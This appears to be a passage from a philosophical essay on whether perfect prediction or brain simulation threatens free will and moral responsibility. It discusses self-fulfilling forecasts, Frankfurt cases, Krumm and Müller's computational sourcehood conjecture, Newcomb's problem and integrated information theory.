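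In 1954, the economists Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed more generally that a public forecast can still be right if it takes its own effect into account. Many people then thought that public forecasts about society were bound to undermine themselves. Simon studied election polls, which may lead some voters to support the underdog and others to join the winning side. Grunberg and Modigliani studied forecasts in economics.

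Let x be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the share she gets once people have read it. A correct forecast is a fixed point, a value for which f(x) = x. Suppose that f is continuous, so a small change in the forecast never makes the vote jump suddenly. Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, f(x) must equal x for some x from 0 to 1.

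Suppose sympathy for the underdog gives f(x) = 0.8 − 0.5x. If the pollster privately expects 80 per cent and publishes that figure, the candidate gets only 40 per cent. But a published forecast of about 53.3 per cent comes true, because 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.533 is about 0.533. Real votes come in whole numbers, so the match may not be exact, but it will be close if only a few people change their minds at any one figure.

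The same reasoning applies to a single person if her *probability* of acting responds to the forecast. Suppose that Carla dislikes being predictable, and that when she hears there is a probability x that she will take the stairs, the probability that she takes them becomes 1 − x. If the machine forecasts 30 per cent, the probability becomes 70 per cent, and if it then revises its forecast to 70, the probability returns to 30, so further revisions would keep alternating between the two. But the machine can correctly tell her 50 per cent, the solution of x = 1 − x.

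Percentages do not help with a yes-or-no defier like Bob. If he hears a figure below 50 per cent, he certainly accepts, and if he hears 50 or more, he certainly refuses. His probability of accepting jumps from 1 to 0 at 50 per cent and never equals the forecast.

If Carla's choices are a matter of chance, a machine that tells her "50 per cent" could still be a complete predictor in Aaronson's sense. If her choices are determined, 50 per cent is only an average over many mornings. A full simulation could then predict what she will do today after hearing "50 per cent", but that prediction would have to be kept from her.

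### A light that flashes before you press

Ted Chiang's short story "What's Expected of Us" (2005) is about the Predictor, a device with a button and a green light that always flashes one second before you press the button. Why Evolution Is True's *A very short story on (the absence of) free will* (2020) quotes the story at length. In these extracts, people who try to press before a flash always see the flash first, and those who wait for a flash, intending not to press after it, never see one. The narrator warns that "there's no way to fool a Predictor", and a third of the people who play with one end up in hospital because they stop feeding themselves.

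A faster simulation could defeat both of these attempts. If someone will press whatever the light does, the device can flash, and she will press. If she won't press whether or not the light flashes, the device can stay dark. These responses are like the first two rows of Bob's table.

But suppose she decides to press at noon if and only if the light was dark one second earlier. If the device flashes, she does not press, and the flash was a false alarm. If it stays dark, she presses without warning. A correct prediction would have to match what she does, but she does the opposite of what the device predicts, so it would again have to satisfy P = not-P. The device could ensure that a flash came before every press by flashing all day, but then most of its flashes would be false alarms.

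A second also gives her plenty of time. Schultze-Kraft put the point of no return for simple movements at about 200 milliseconds before they begin, so a simulation that flashed its prediction only a tenth of a second beforehand might usually be right about a person. It would still be wrong about a light sensor connected to a fast enough motor.

Chiang's device uses a circuit that sends a signal back in time, not a simulation, so the press itself causes the earlier flash. Ismael compares the paradox of predictability to such loops, including John Earman's rocket, which is programmed to fire a probe into its own past unless it has already detected the probe's return. A consistent history is possible only if something goes wrong, such as the sensor failing. In Chiang's world, a woman who tried to follow the noon plan would likewise slip, forget or change her mind every time.

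No such accidents have to happen with a simulation, because the history is consistent even if she follows her plan and the device is wrong. Determinism therefore doesn't guarantee that the device will keep being right, and the story gives us no reason to expect that a faster simulation of the brain could make people feel trapped in this way.

### What a box with two lights proves

Being able to defy any prediction is not enough for free will, because simple machines can do it too. According to Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, this ability gives a concrete, practical sense in which our actions are free, and it is compatible with deterministic laws. But the two-light box has the same ability. Syrakos gives an even simpler example, which nobody would say has free will: a program of about a dozen lines that has the user predict whether it will choose "true" or "false" and then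 prints the opposite.

Syrakos would like libertarianism to be true, and he first hopes that defying a perfect prediction would prove it. He concludes that the paradox is not evidence about freedom or determinism. When the computer tells him its prediction, it also affects his brain, and a purely physical brain could respond by defying the prediction. He thinks the situation seems paradoxical because we call one event a "prediction" of another. If we describe the domino room without that word, the computer is programmed to produce a combination of block and domino that the laws do not allow, so its failure is unsurprising.

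This seems right about strict ability. In a deterministic world, Bob could do only one thing given the past, the laws of nature and the slip he actually read. His resolution to be contrary is part of the past that determined what he did.

Rummens and Cuypers agree that unpredictability is not enough for freedom, and add that freedom does not require it. If someone predicts that you will help your neighbour mend a shed, and you see no reason not to, you can hear the prediction, help, and be no less free. They think people have what they call take-it-or-leave-it control, which is more interesting than automatic defiance. A person who hears a prediction can go along with it or reject it, depending on what else she learns. She might reject it if she found out that the predictor was trying to manipulate her, or that the prediction rested on an urge she did not want to act on. This control could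 work through deterministic processes. They suggest, without arguing for it in detail, that it is an essential part of free agency.

Ismael uses the puzzle to improve on Lloyd's account, which was that people feel free because they cannot in general know their decisions without deliberating. She argues that a quick and easy way to predict a decision would make no difference, because Bob could take the prediction into account and reject it. She compares a decision to an oracle's answer to the question "What answer are you about to give?", which will be true whatever the oracle says. Bob likewise cannot be wrong about what he decides, so he can settle the question by deciding and needs no evidence beforehand. This explains well why the future seems open to someone deliberating, but it would seem just as open if he lacked the strict ability to do otherwise.

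Defiance is therefore better evidence for some of the weaker abilities. If Bob refuses after reading "accept" and would have accepted after reading "refuse", what he does depends on what he learns, and he can do either in the conditional sense. The box also responds to input, but only to one kind and always in the same way. By contrast, Bob might read "accept", feel the urge to refuse, remember how much his family needs the money, and take the job.

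## A predictor that can also intervene

Suppose that Bob has been offered a job by a firm that he knows swindles pensioners. Black, who owns the firm, has secretly put a device in Bob's brain and connected it to the simulation. If the simulation's output on Monday is "accept", the device stays off all week. If the output is "refuse", the device will stimulate Bob's brain on Friday and make him decide to accept. The output is "accept", the device stays off, and on Friday Bob decides that he cares more about the salary than about the pensioners.

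Unlike the slip in the drawer, Black's device would have stopped Bob from refusing. The device itself seems to remove an alternative, so it seems to support premise 3 of the fast-simulation argument better than any forecast does. But philosophers mostly use such devices to attack premise 1, that an act is free only if the agent could have done otherwise, because Bob seems to deserve exactly as much blame as he would without the device.

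### Black and Jones

According to the principle of alternative possibilities, which applies the idea behind premise 1 to moral responsibility, someone is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) uses "morally responsible" to mean being a proper object of attitudes such as praise, blame and resentment. The principle usually allows for what the person could have done earlier. Tom, who gets violent when drunk, may be unable to stop himself from punching someone, but we still blame him if he could have stayed sober.

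Until the late 1960s, both sides in the debate about determinism usually took the principle for granted. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that it is false. The cases that make it look true involve coercion, hypnosis or compulsion, where whatever removes a person's alternatives also makes him act. Frankfurt separated these two effects with an example. Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does that same thing. If he panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible for the act. If he instead stays calm and acts on his original reasons, he seems fully responsible, even though he would have given in to the threat if he had not already decided.

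An opponent could object that the calm Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones will decide to do something else, Black will make sure that Jones decides to do what Black wants, and does it. He might use a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's nerves. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt did not say what "could have done otherwise" means. He invited anyone with a theory of it to give Black whatever powers would remove the ability according to that theory.

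Frankfurt concluded that Jones had no alternative and was just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Jones's inability to do otherwise played no part in his action, and he would have done the same thing for the same reasons if he had been able to do otherwise. Frankfurt proposed a narrower principle, which excuses a person for an action if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise.

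In a version from *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), Jones poisons a man called Smith. If Jones had not, Black would have manipulated him into shooting Smith. Let P mean that Jones poisons Smith, B that Black intervenes, and D that Smith dies:

- B = not-P
- D = P or B

So D = P or not-P, which is true whatever Jones does. But in fact P is true and B is false. The poison kills Smith, and Black, who is only a backup, isn't needed.

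A definition of responsibility based on the principle does not account for this. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), which models decisions such as a nuclear launch by a president and two officers, defines a person as responsible for an outcome if they had a strategy to prevent it. Jones had no such strategy, so by this definition he is not responsible for Smith's death. The paper calls the idea Frankfurt's principle, although Frankfurt stated it to refute it.

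Black needs a way to tell what Jones will decide. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to decide on one action and never when he is about to decide on the other. He added that a programmed machine could take Black's place. John Martin Fischer described one in *Responsibility and Control* (1982). While removing a tumour from Jones's brain, a surgeon implants a device that lets a computer monitor how Jones is going to vote and change his decision if necessary. With a fast simulation, Black could predict the decision as he would from the twitch, but days earlier.

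### Early and late interveners

In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes two kinds of intervener Black could be. A conditional intervener reacts when Jones begins to make an unwanted decision. A counterfactual intervener reacts to an earlier sign, such as a blush a moment beforehand or, in a deterministic universe with a Laplacean predictor, the state of the world before Jones was born.

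Conditional interveners cannot refute the principle, because they leave Jones able to begin deciding otherwise. Vihvelin accepts that such stories prove the weaker claim that a person can be responsible for an unavoidable action if it resulted from a choice he could have avoided. John Wilkes Booth would still be responsible for killing Lincoln if someone had been waiting to force him to do it. Though Vihvelin is a compatibilist, she considers the whole literature on these cases a dead end.

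Black's device relies on Monday's output, so it is a counterfactual intervener. Whether it would have stopped Bob from refusing depends on how we imagine a world in which he was going to refuse. If his brain was already slightly different on Monday, the output would have been "refuse" and the device would have made him accept. But on Lewis's account, the difference is a small miracle just before the decision, so Monday's output would still have been "accept", the device would have stayed off, and nothing would have stopped Bob from refusing. To prevent this, Black would have to keep monitoring Bob until he had finished deciding. The device would then be a conditional intervener, which lets Bob begin to refuse.

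### A flicker of freedom

Even if Black can prevent every unwanted decision, Jones could still have shown the other sign, since his face might have twitched or failed to twitch. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to matter. Fischer (2012) argues in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases* that if alternatives make people responsible, they have to be "robust", which requires at least that they involve voluntary behaviour, and a twitch is involuntary. The alternative is even slighter with a simulation, since the other sign would be a slightly different pattern of activity in Bob's brain on Monday, which he would never have noticed.

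Capes and Swenson (2016) defend a better flicker in *Frankfurt cases*. In their example, Jones is an assassin who decides to kill Smith, and they say he is to blame for deciding *on his own* to do so. He could have avoided that, because if he had not decided on his own, Black's device would have made the decision for him. Frankfurt himself granted that it was in a way up to Jones whether he acted on his own.

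Fischer objects that Jones would not have freely done anything in that case, since the device would have taken over. Capes and Swenson answer with the example of Marla, who is wondering whether to go to a party. At a given moment she has not decided to go, to stay at home, or to put off the decision. She could have decided at that moment, and nothing interferes with her, so she freely omits to decide without first choosing not to decide. Jones could likewise have freely omitted to decide on his own, and the device would then have reacted to his omission.

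Eleonore Stump objected in *The Flicker of Freedom* (1999) to treating "deciding on one's own" as a separate action. Capes and Swenson reply that they do not need to treat it as one, because they are just being precise about what Jones is to blame for. Linda Zagzebski objected that Jones would escape blame for his decision by luck, just because Black exists. They answer that he may deserve just as much blame, but for something slightly different. Capes develops the defence at book length in *Moral responsibility and the flicker of freedom* (2023), where he argues that Frankfurt's cases support the principle.

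This reply saves the principle, but it doesn't much help someone who wants the simulation to excuse Bob. Capes and Swenson can blame him for accepting on his own, because he could have avoided doing that, and they can blame him as severely as we would have without the device.

### What a perfect simulation does to the dilemma

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet objected to the sign that Black relies on in Frankfurt's case. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, something before the decision determined it, and a libertarian will deny that Jones is responsible. If it does not, Jones could have decided otherwise after giving the sign, and that alternative is much more than a flicker. Either way, Frankfurt's case does not give us a person who is clearly responsible and clearly has no alternative.

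Frankfurt tried to avoid assuming determinism. He pointed out that the twitch could be causally related to the decision without anything earlier having determined the twitch. A simulation that predicts Friday's decision with certainty makes the assumption much harder to avoid, because everything that matters to the decision must be determined from Monday onwards. A libertarian like Kane could still hold Bob responsible because of earlier self-forming actions, but then those actions provide the alternatives that his responsibility requires.

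If Bob's decision is undetermined, even a perfect simulation can give only the exact probability of each choice. Suppose it gives a 98 per cent chance that he will accept. If Black leaves the device off, Bob may still refuse, but if Black switches it on to be safe, Bob accepts because of the device and is no longer responsible for accepting. Nothing in Monday's data settles what Bob will do, so a better computer would not help.

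Fischer (1995) pointed out in *Libertarianism and Avoidability* that Widerker's criticism assumes there are no truths about what a person *would* freely do unless something determines them. The sixteenth-century theologian Luis de Molina believed in such undetermined truths. If they exist, a God who knew them could tell Black what Jones was going to decide, but a simulation could not, because it works only from the laws of nature and the state of the brain and its surroundings.

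Fischer's later paper instead accepts determinism and argues in two steps. In his example, Jones involuntarily raises his left eyebrow if he is going to choose the Democrat and his right eyebrow if he is going to choose the Republican. Black wants Jones to vote for the Democrat, sees the left eyebrow go up and does nothing. Fischer first concludes only that *if* Jones is not responsible, his inability to do otherwise is not the reason. He does not ask us to agree that Jones is responsible, or to assume that determinism by itself removes alternatives. He then argues that determinism does not threaten responsibility in any other way.

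Incompatibilists can resist the conditional conclusion. They think determinism had already removed Jones's alternatives before Black came along, so Black's irrelevance shows only that his way of removing them is harmless. Black contributes nothing to what Jones does, whereas determining causes produce the action as well as ruling out the others. In that respect, they are more like the threat that makes Jones panic.

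### Cases without a forecast

In *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998), Alfred Mele and David Robb tried to avoid the dilemma by removing the sign. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will make Jones decide at noon to do what Black wants, unless Jones makes that decision on his own at noon. The process doesn't depend on a forecast or interfere with Jones's deliberation, which is as undetermined as a libertarian could want, and at noon Jones makes the decision on his own.

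For this to work, Black must also have disabled whatever in Jones's brain would have carried out a different decision. David Hunt proposed a simpler case in which every neural pathway to another decision is blocked, although Jones's thinking never reaches the blocks. Critics reply that if only one decision can occur in a brain, that brain seems to determine the decision. Defenders must hold that an event can be inevitable even if its actual causes did not make it inevitable. That seems coherent, but it is hard to be confident that Jones's decision is an example.

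In Derk Pereboom's version, Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. He will decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurs to him, and even then he might not. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make him choose to cheat if such a reason occurs to him with enough force. Joe cheats without one occurring to him, though it could have at any moment. The absence of such a reason does not guarantee that he will cheat, because one could still occur to him. But he cannot decide to be honest without first having a thought that would trigger the device.

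The obvious reply is that Joe could have thought harder about morality. The case needs that possibility, because Joe would seem less blameworthy if he were incapable of moral thought. Nadine Elzein generalises this problem. The redesigned cases need an alternative that makes the agent seem responsible, but that alternative must also be irrelevant to whether he is responsible. She thinks no case can meet both requirements. *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases* (Lockie 2014) also rejects Pereboom's later versions.

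Paskell (2025), in *A Dilemma for Buffered Alternatives*, argued that such cases move the responsibility to an earlier point. If Joe is to blame, he is to blame for provisional decisions or choices that formed his character, and nothing in the story shows that he lacked alternatives then. Pereboom could describe a Joe who never made any such choices, but it would then be harder to see why it should be his fault that a thought didn't occur to him.

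These are probably the best cases against the principle, and none of them requires anyone to predict a decision. Mele and Robb's process operates at noon regardless of any prediction, and the neuroscientist's device only has to detect a thought when it occurs, so a faster simulation would add nothing to either.

### Why believe the principle at all?

According to Fischer, by 2012 some journals had stopped publishing articles about Frankfurt's cases. Storrs-Fox (2025), in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*, reports that there is still no consensus on them and asks instead what reason there was to believe the principle. One common reason comes from cases like the following. Someone slips Krishani a drug in her coffee, and it slows her reactions so much that she cannot avoid hitting a pedestrian. She does not seem responsible, and her inability seems to explain why.

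Storrs-Fox changes the story so that Krishani keeps her ability to avoid the pedestrian, but the drug makes it slightly less reliable and this time it fails. She still does not seem responsible, although she could have done otherwise. He suggests she is excused in both versions because the drug impelled her to act as she did. If so, we do not need the principle to explain the original case. Nothing comparable impelled Bob to take the job.

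In *Excuses and Alternatives*, Chevarie-Cossette compares two bus drivers who lose control of their vehicles. One can only crash into a wall, while the other could also steer into a ravine. The extra option doesn't change how much we blame the second driver, so merely having an alternative cannot be what matters. People may instead need an alternative that they could reasonably be expected to take. But Chevarie-Cossette argues that lacking one is a good excuse only if we judge what was reasonable by the person's own information, and that this excuse does not support the principle. By that standard, a hidden device gives Bob no excuse, because he didn't know it was there.

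A better defence of the principle is that "ought" implies "can". If Bob is to blame for joining the firm, he ought to have refused, and if he ought to have refused, he could have. This argument covers only blame, because a person who deserves praise has already done what she ought to do. It also doesn't specify which sense of "could" is relevant. Black's idle device leaves Bob's general abilities and dispositions intact, so some philosophers say he could have refused in the sense the principle requires. In *Alternative possibilities in context*, Kaiserman examines the reply that "could have" changes its meaning with the context and concludes that this reply fails.

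### Responsibility without the ability to do otherwise

Fischer defends semicompatibilism, the view that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility whether or not it is compatible with the ability to do otherwise. He and Mark Ravizza base it on a distinction between two kinds of control. In their example, Sally is taking a driving lesson in a car with dual controls, and she steers to the right. The instructor lets her, but would have steered right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally has *guidance control* because she steered the car, but she lacks *regulative control* because she could not have made it go another way. Fischer and Ravizza think that responsibility requires only guidance control.

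A person has guidance control only if the process that actually produced the action responds to reasons. Bob's acceptance came from his ordinary deliberation, so we imagine the same deliberation, without Black's device, receiving different reasons. If Bob would have refused on learning that the police were about to arrest the firm's directors, his deliberation responds to at least some reasons, even though the device would have prevented the refusal. If the device had switched on, it would have produced the acceptance whatever reasons he had, and he would not have had guidance control.

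Rejecting the principle does not by itself establish semicompatibilism, because an incompatibilist can agree with Frankfurt, as Fischer pointed out in 1982. One version of van Inwagen's consequence argument replaces "has a choice about" with "is responsible for", so it does not depend on alternatives. If this argument is sound and determinism is true, Bob is not responsible for accepting. A semicompatibilist has to deny that a lack of responsibility for the past and the laws always carries over to their consequences. They can say, for instance, that it does not carry over when the consequences come about through a person's own response to reasons. *Why Frankfurt-style cases don't help (much)* accepts that people can be responsible without alternatives, but argues that they need certain powers that determinism arguably excludes.

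Premise 1 is about acting freely, whereas Frankfurt's principle is about being responsible for what one does. If people are responsible only for what they do freely, a successful Frankfurt case also refutes premise 1, because Jones is responsible, and so acts freely, despite having no alternative. Someone can keep premise 1 by making alternatives part of the definition of free will, but the conclusion of the fast-simulation argument then matters less, because Bob could be to blame for helping to swindle pensioners even though he did not accept the job of his own free will.

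## Whether the simulation makes the agent's decision

Lloyd's computer may still disturb someone who thinks free will does not require alternatives, because the decision may seem to have come from the machine or from the data it scanned. This worry is about sourcehood, or whether the decision was really the agent's own. Aaronson sets this question aside because he thinks science cannot answer it. Whatever the evidence, a sceptic could say that God, the universe or an impersonating demon had made the decision. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, are more hopeful and look for a version of sourcehood that computer science could make precise.

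### John the cook

They introduce the idea with John Smith, a talented and emotional cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. On others he thinks of his travels in Vietnam and makes pho. Suppose physics is deterministic and a computer can calculate it exactly. One evening, scientists build a huge machine around John's home and scan everything inside, including his brain. A powerful computer will then simulate the night and the following morning. The scientists do not know how long this will take, so before the simulation starts they lock the computer and data in a safe, where nothing that happens later can affect the result.

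If the simulation finishes before breakfast, the scientists can show John that the computer predicted the omelette before he had thought about his wife. If it finishes after breakfast, they can invite him to the laboratory and open the safe in front of him. Either way, they may be tempted to tell him that his thoughts that morning had no effect on what he cooked, because the computer used only the state of his home the night before.

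Krumm and Müller argue that John must be free in both cases or in neither. He is troubled because the computer seems to have reached his decision without the memory he considers essential to it, and he would be just as troubled if the computer had taken a week. They conclude that neither the computer's speed nor Lloyd's theorems about how long a prediction must take is relevant to whether he is free.

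If a computer finished simulating John's brain on Tuesday, few people would think it had made his decision about what to eat for breakfast on Monday. If the timing makes no difference to who decides, a simulation that finishes before breakfast doesn't make his decision either.

The scientists' remark to John is also mistaken, regardless of what happened in the safe. The state of his home in the evening led to the omelette through his thoughts in the morning. If a forecaster predicts today that heavy rain tonight will flood the river tomorrow, the rain still causes the flood.

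Krumm and Müller reject the remark for another reason. They ask whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts to get the right answer. If it could typically get the answer by a drastic shortcut or an unrelated method, they think John would be right to worry. But if every successful simulation has to contain something that corresponds to his memory of his wife, he may be the source of his decision after all. They suggest identifying John with the structures that are relevant to how his brain works, rather than with the particular material it is made of. On this view, the process in the safe is another representation of John, and his decision comes from him wherever a computer reproduces it.

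### The conjecture

To turn this into a question about algorithms, Krumm and Müller treat John as a Turing machine T. Its input x is the state of his brain and home in the evening, and its output T(x) is what he does, including his breakfast. The computer in the safe is a universal machine U, which can do the work of any other Turing machine if it receives a description of it, p_T. For every T, and every x on which T eventually stops,

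U(p_T, x) = T(x).

The formula requires only that the two machines give the same output. Krumm and Müller conjecture that for a large class of machines T, any universal machine U that gives T's output must, for most inputs, also produce exact copies of T's successive states, in some suitable form, as it runs. They call this property of T computational sourcehood. It rules out slow methods that avoid T's own steps as well as fast ones, whereas Wolfram's computational irreducibility rules out only the fast ones.

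Universal machines in textbooks do simulate step by step. In one that Krumm and Müller take from a 1977 textbook by Hennie, T is a list of rules such as "in state 1, on reading 0, write 1, move right and go to state 2". The tape of U has a small space for notes, the list of T's rules and a copy of T's tape. U repeats the following cycle:

1. It copies T's current state, and the symbol T is reading, into the notes.
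2. It searches the list for the rule that applies.
3. It changes the copy of T's tape as the rule requires and moves the marker that indicates T's position.

At the end of each cycle, anyone who knows the layout can read off the state T would be in. If the computer in the safe works like this, it contains something that corresponds to each of John's thoughts. It is difficult to say whether every universal machine has to work in a similar way.

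### Shortcuts, clocks and codes

The simplest version of the conjecture, that every universal machine simulates *every* other machine step by step, is false. Let T be a machine that receives a string of 20 digits, works out the 1,048,576th prime number, and stops without any output. Someone could build a universal machine that recognises T's description and stops at once. The same trick works on infinitely many other machines, made by adding idle states to T.

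Krumm and Müller therefore restrict the conjecture to a large class of machines that are neither trivial nor extremely wasteful. They also have to define what it means for T's states to appear in U. Their first idea is that some simple function maps U's states to T's, as in Hennie's machine. But they cannot find a satisfactory definition of "simple".

If the only simple function is the one that leaves U's state unchanged, U can simulate only machines that match it at every step. But if every computable function counts as simple, a machine that only adds one mark to its tape at each step can simulate any machine T, because a function could count the marks, run T for that many steps, and report T's state. The timer on John's oven would then count as a simulation of John. Requiring the function to be fast doesn't rule this out, because it can run one step of T per mark in the time it takes to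 read the marks.

Encryption causes the opposite problem. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that goes through all of T's steps but encrypts T's working memory, apart from the one or two cells it is using. The key takes exponentially long to compute, so no function that could reasonably be called simple can read T's states. A limit on speed therefore admits the clock, which simulates nothing, and excludes a machine that does simulate T step by step. Their argument about encryption is informal and depends on three assumptions that they do not prove.

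In Krumm and Müller's final version, the function that reads off T's states must preserve structure but need not be simple. If two states of T are close, for example because they differ in only one digit, U must represent them by states that are also close. The clock fails this test because it may represent two almost identical states of T by counts that are very far apart. The encrypting machine seems to pass, since changing one digit of T's memory changes one digit of the encrypted copy. But Krumm and Müller have no rigorous definition of "close", and they doubt that counting differing digits is the best one. They leave the conjecture unproved.

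### What changed between the two versions

The paper first appeared in 2021 as a preprint, *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, which was explicitly about free will. The 2023 version mostly uses "free agency" instead, because philosophers associate free will with human traits such as deserving praise and blame. It uses the story of John only to motivate a technical question.

A less obvious change affects what the conjecture could imply about John. In the preprint, each universal machine has to simulate most other machines step by step, but different universal machines can take shortcuts with different ones. Krumm and Müller wrote there that the conjecture seemed to need this leeway to have any chance of being true. They also accepted that John might then have computational sourcehood with respect to many computers but not all. The 2023 version instead describes a single class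 of machines that *every* universal machine has to simulate step by step. If John belongs to that class, no universal machine can typically predict his breakfasts correctly without reproducing his thoughts.

This stronger claim is harder to defend. Merge sort and heapsort are both efficient ways to sort a list, but they go through different intermediate arrangements. Someone could build a universal machine that recognises a merge sort program and runs heapsort instead. It would always produce the correct list without going through the original program's states. Merge sort would then lack computational sourcehood, although it is neither trivial nor wasteful. The same might be true of any program whose results can be reached by a different method, and we do not know whether John's decisions are like that.

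It is also unclear why John should care whether a shortcut can predict his choice. Suppose his neighbour has noticed that he makes the omelette on his wedding anniversary, and can predict it from the calendar. The neighbour's prediction doesn't use John's memories, but John still makes the omelette because he remembers his wife. A shortcut should worry him only if it works because his thoughts make no difference, as in the imagined prediction of Bob's decision from his blood sugar.

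Computational sourcehood does not seem to be enough for authorship either. If a hypnotist had made John crave maple syrup, a step-by-step simulation would have to reproduce the effects of the hypnosis, so John would still count as the source of his choice of breakfast. The conjecture would also make many ordinary programs the sources of their outputs, including programs that have no thoughts or reasons.

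### Predictors as copies

Aaronson has a more direct argument that the simulation is another John. He thinks there is no observable difference between a perfect predictor of your actions and a second copy of you. If two things respond to every situation exactly as you would, he asks what right we have to call one the real you and the other a mere model.

His argument applies only to something that would match your behaviour in *every* situation, so a computer that correctly predicts one breakfast choice need not be a copy of anyone. The argument also relies entirely on outward behaviour. A general proof of computational sourcehood would strengthen it by showing that a universal machine that matched your behaviour would have to reproduce your thoughts as well.

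If perfect predictors are copies, people will face strange decisions. If you made a backup of yourself before a dangerous climb and came home safely, you would have to decide whether deleting it would be murder, suicide or neither. You could also travel to Mars by having a machine there build a new body from a scan of you, but somebody would then have to decide what to do with the person still on Earth. Before the scan, you might wonder which of the two you would wake up as.

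Aaronson adapts another puzzle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. You are unconscious in a white room while an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she wakes you. If it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes each one in an identical white room. When you wake up, how likely is it that the coin landed heads? Many people say one half.

Now suppose that if the coin lands heads, 999 of the thousand rooms are blue and only one is white. You wake up in a white room. The chance of that was 1 in 1,000 if the coin landed heads, and it was certain if the coin landed tails. Anyone who would have said one half before seeing the colour of the room should now give heads a probability of

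0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 1) ≈ 0.001.

You can get one half in this second case by first treating heads as a thousand times as likely as tails, because a thousand of you would wake up if the coin landed heads. But then, in the first case, you would be almost certain that a fair coin had landed heads merely because you had woken up. As Bostrom pointed out, it seems inconsistent to answer one half in both cases.

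Aaronson thinks these difficulties are a good reason to care whether anyone could copy a mind, though he does not take them as evidence that nobody could. A person who might be one of several copies needs some answer to these difficulties before she can use science to predict what she will experience next.

### The chooser in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box, or both it and a second box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the first box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. It has been right about everyone so far, so people who took one box got $1,000,000 and people who took both got $1,000. But the first box is already filled or empty when you choose, so taking both gets you $1,000 more either way.

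In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) thinks the predictor would have to simulate your brain in detail to be so accurate, because any of your memories might affect your choice. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. If they are right, the simulation is a conscious being with your memories, and you cannot tell whether you are that being. If you are, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, without influencing the past. Neal concludes that you should take one box, as long as you care about the real you or were going to give the money to charity anyway.

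Aaronson came up with the same idea independently. He adds that you could base your choice on anything, such as whether the name of a childhood friend has an even number of letters. He infers that a reliable predictor would need so much information about you that it would contain a copy of you.

You do not need to think it likely that you are the simulation. Let p be the probability that you are. Taking one box gains the original $1,000,000 if you are the simulation and costs you $1,000 if you are the original. One box is therefore the better choice if

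1,000,000p > 1,000(1 − p),

which is true whenever p is greater than 1 in 1,001.

The argument applies only if the predictor uses a detailed simulation. A predictor that relied on a questionnaire and was right nine times out of ten would create much the same dilemma, but it would not contain a simulated person who you might be.

If Neal and Aaronson are right, Lloyd's scenario is less humiliating than it sounds, because a conscious being with your memories and reasons made the decision the computer produced before you did. While you were deliberating, you could not tell whether you were the one in the computer.

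### A prediction with nobody inside

Neal's argument works only if running the right program is enough to create a mind. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) deny this in *Only what exists can cause*, on the basis of integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself as a whole. To measure this power, researchers would find the division of the system into parts that least reduces its influence on itself. The amount of influence lost is written φ. If φ is zero, the system is only a collection of parts and is not conscious as a whole.

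A system can have a high φ while a computer that simulates it has none. Tononi and colleagues compare a system of four logic gates, which has a φ above zero, with a computer of 117 gates that simulates it exactly but has a φ of zero as a whole. Some parts of the computer, such as its memory registers, have a φ above zero, but their structure would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. They think the same is true of digital computers of any size. On this view, a digital computer in John's safe could predict the omelette without anyone in it remembering a wife.

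According to the theory, only conscious wholes exist in an absolute sense, and only what exists in this sense can cause anything. The simulation is not a conscious whole, so it neither exists nor causes anything in its own right. John does exist in this sense, and he causes the omelette when he decides to make it. His neurons do not cause it, because they do not exist in addition to the conscious whole.

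Tononi and colleagues accept that a very fast computer might one day predict people's choices systematically. They explain why this would not matter using two identical rows of dominoes, both set off by one push. When the third domino in the first row falls, you can predict that the fourth domino in both rows will fall, but the third domino knocks over only the fourth one in its own row. In the same way, you could predict someone's choice from the simulated neurons, but those neurons don't cause the choice.

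On their view, you are free because you are conscious of your alternatives and choose between them for reasons. They call this a "fork in the mind" and think it does not require more than one possible future. If you have strong reasons for a choice, you should make the same choice every time in the same circumstances. They conclude, as strong compatibilists do, that free will is compatible with full predictability.

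The point about the dominoes is convincing whether or not the rest of the theory is true. The claim that a simulation does not cause anything is much weaker, because it depends on a special sense of "cause". Tononi and colleagues accept that, in this sense, a rock that rolls down a hill and wrecks an empty car has not properly caused the damage. In the ordinary sense, the rock did cause the damage, and the simulation in Newcomb's problem is also a cause when its result leads someone to put a million dollars in a box.

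A functionalist would also object to the theory's account of who makes a decision. Suppose surgeons replace John's brain overnight with a digital computer that does the same job. In the morning he tells a guest about his wife and starts to make her omelette. When he learns that the guest is allergic to eggs, he makes pho instead. According to the theory, nobody has decided anything, though John would insist that he had. The functionalist would say that the decision was John's because his memories and reasons led to the pho in the same way as before.

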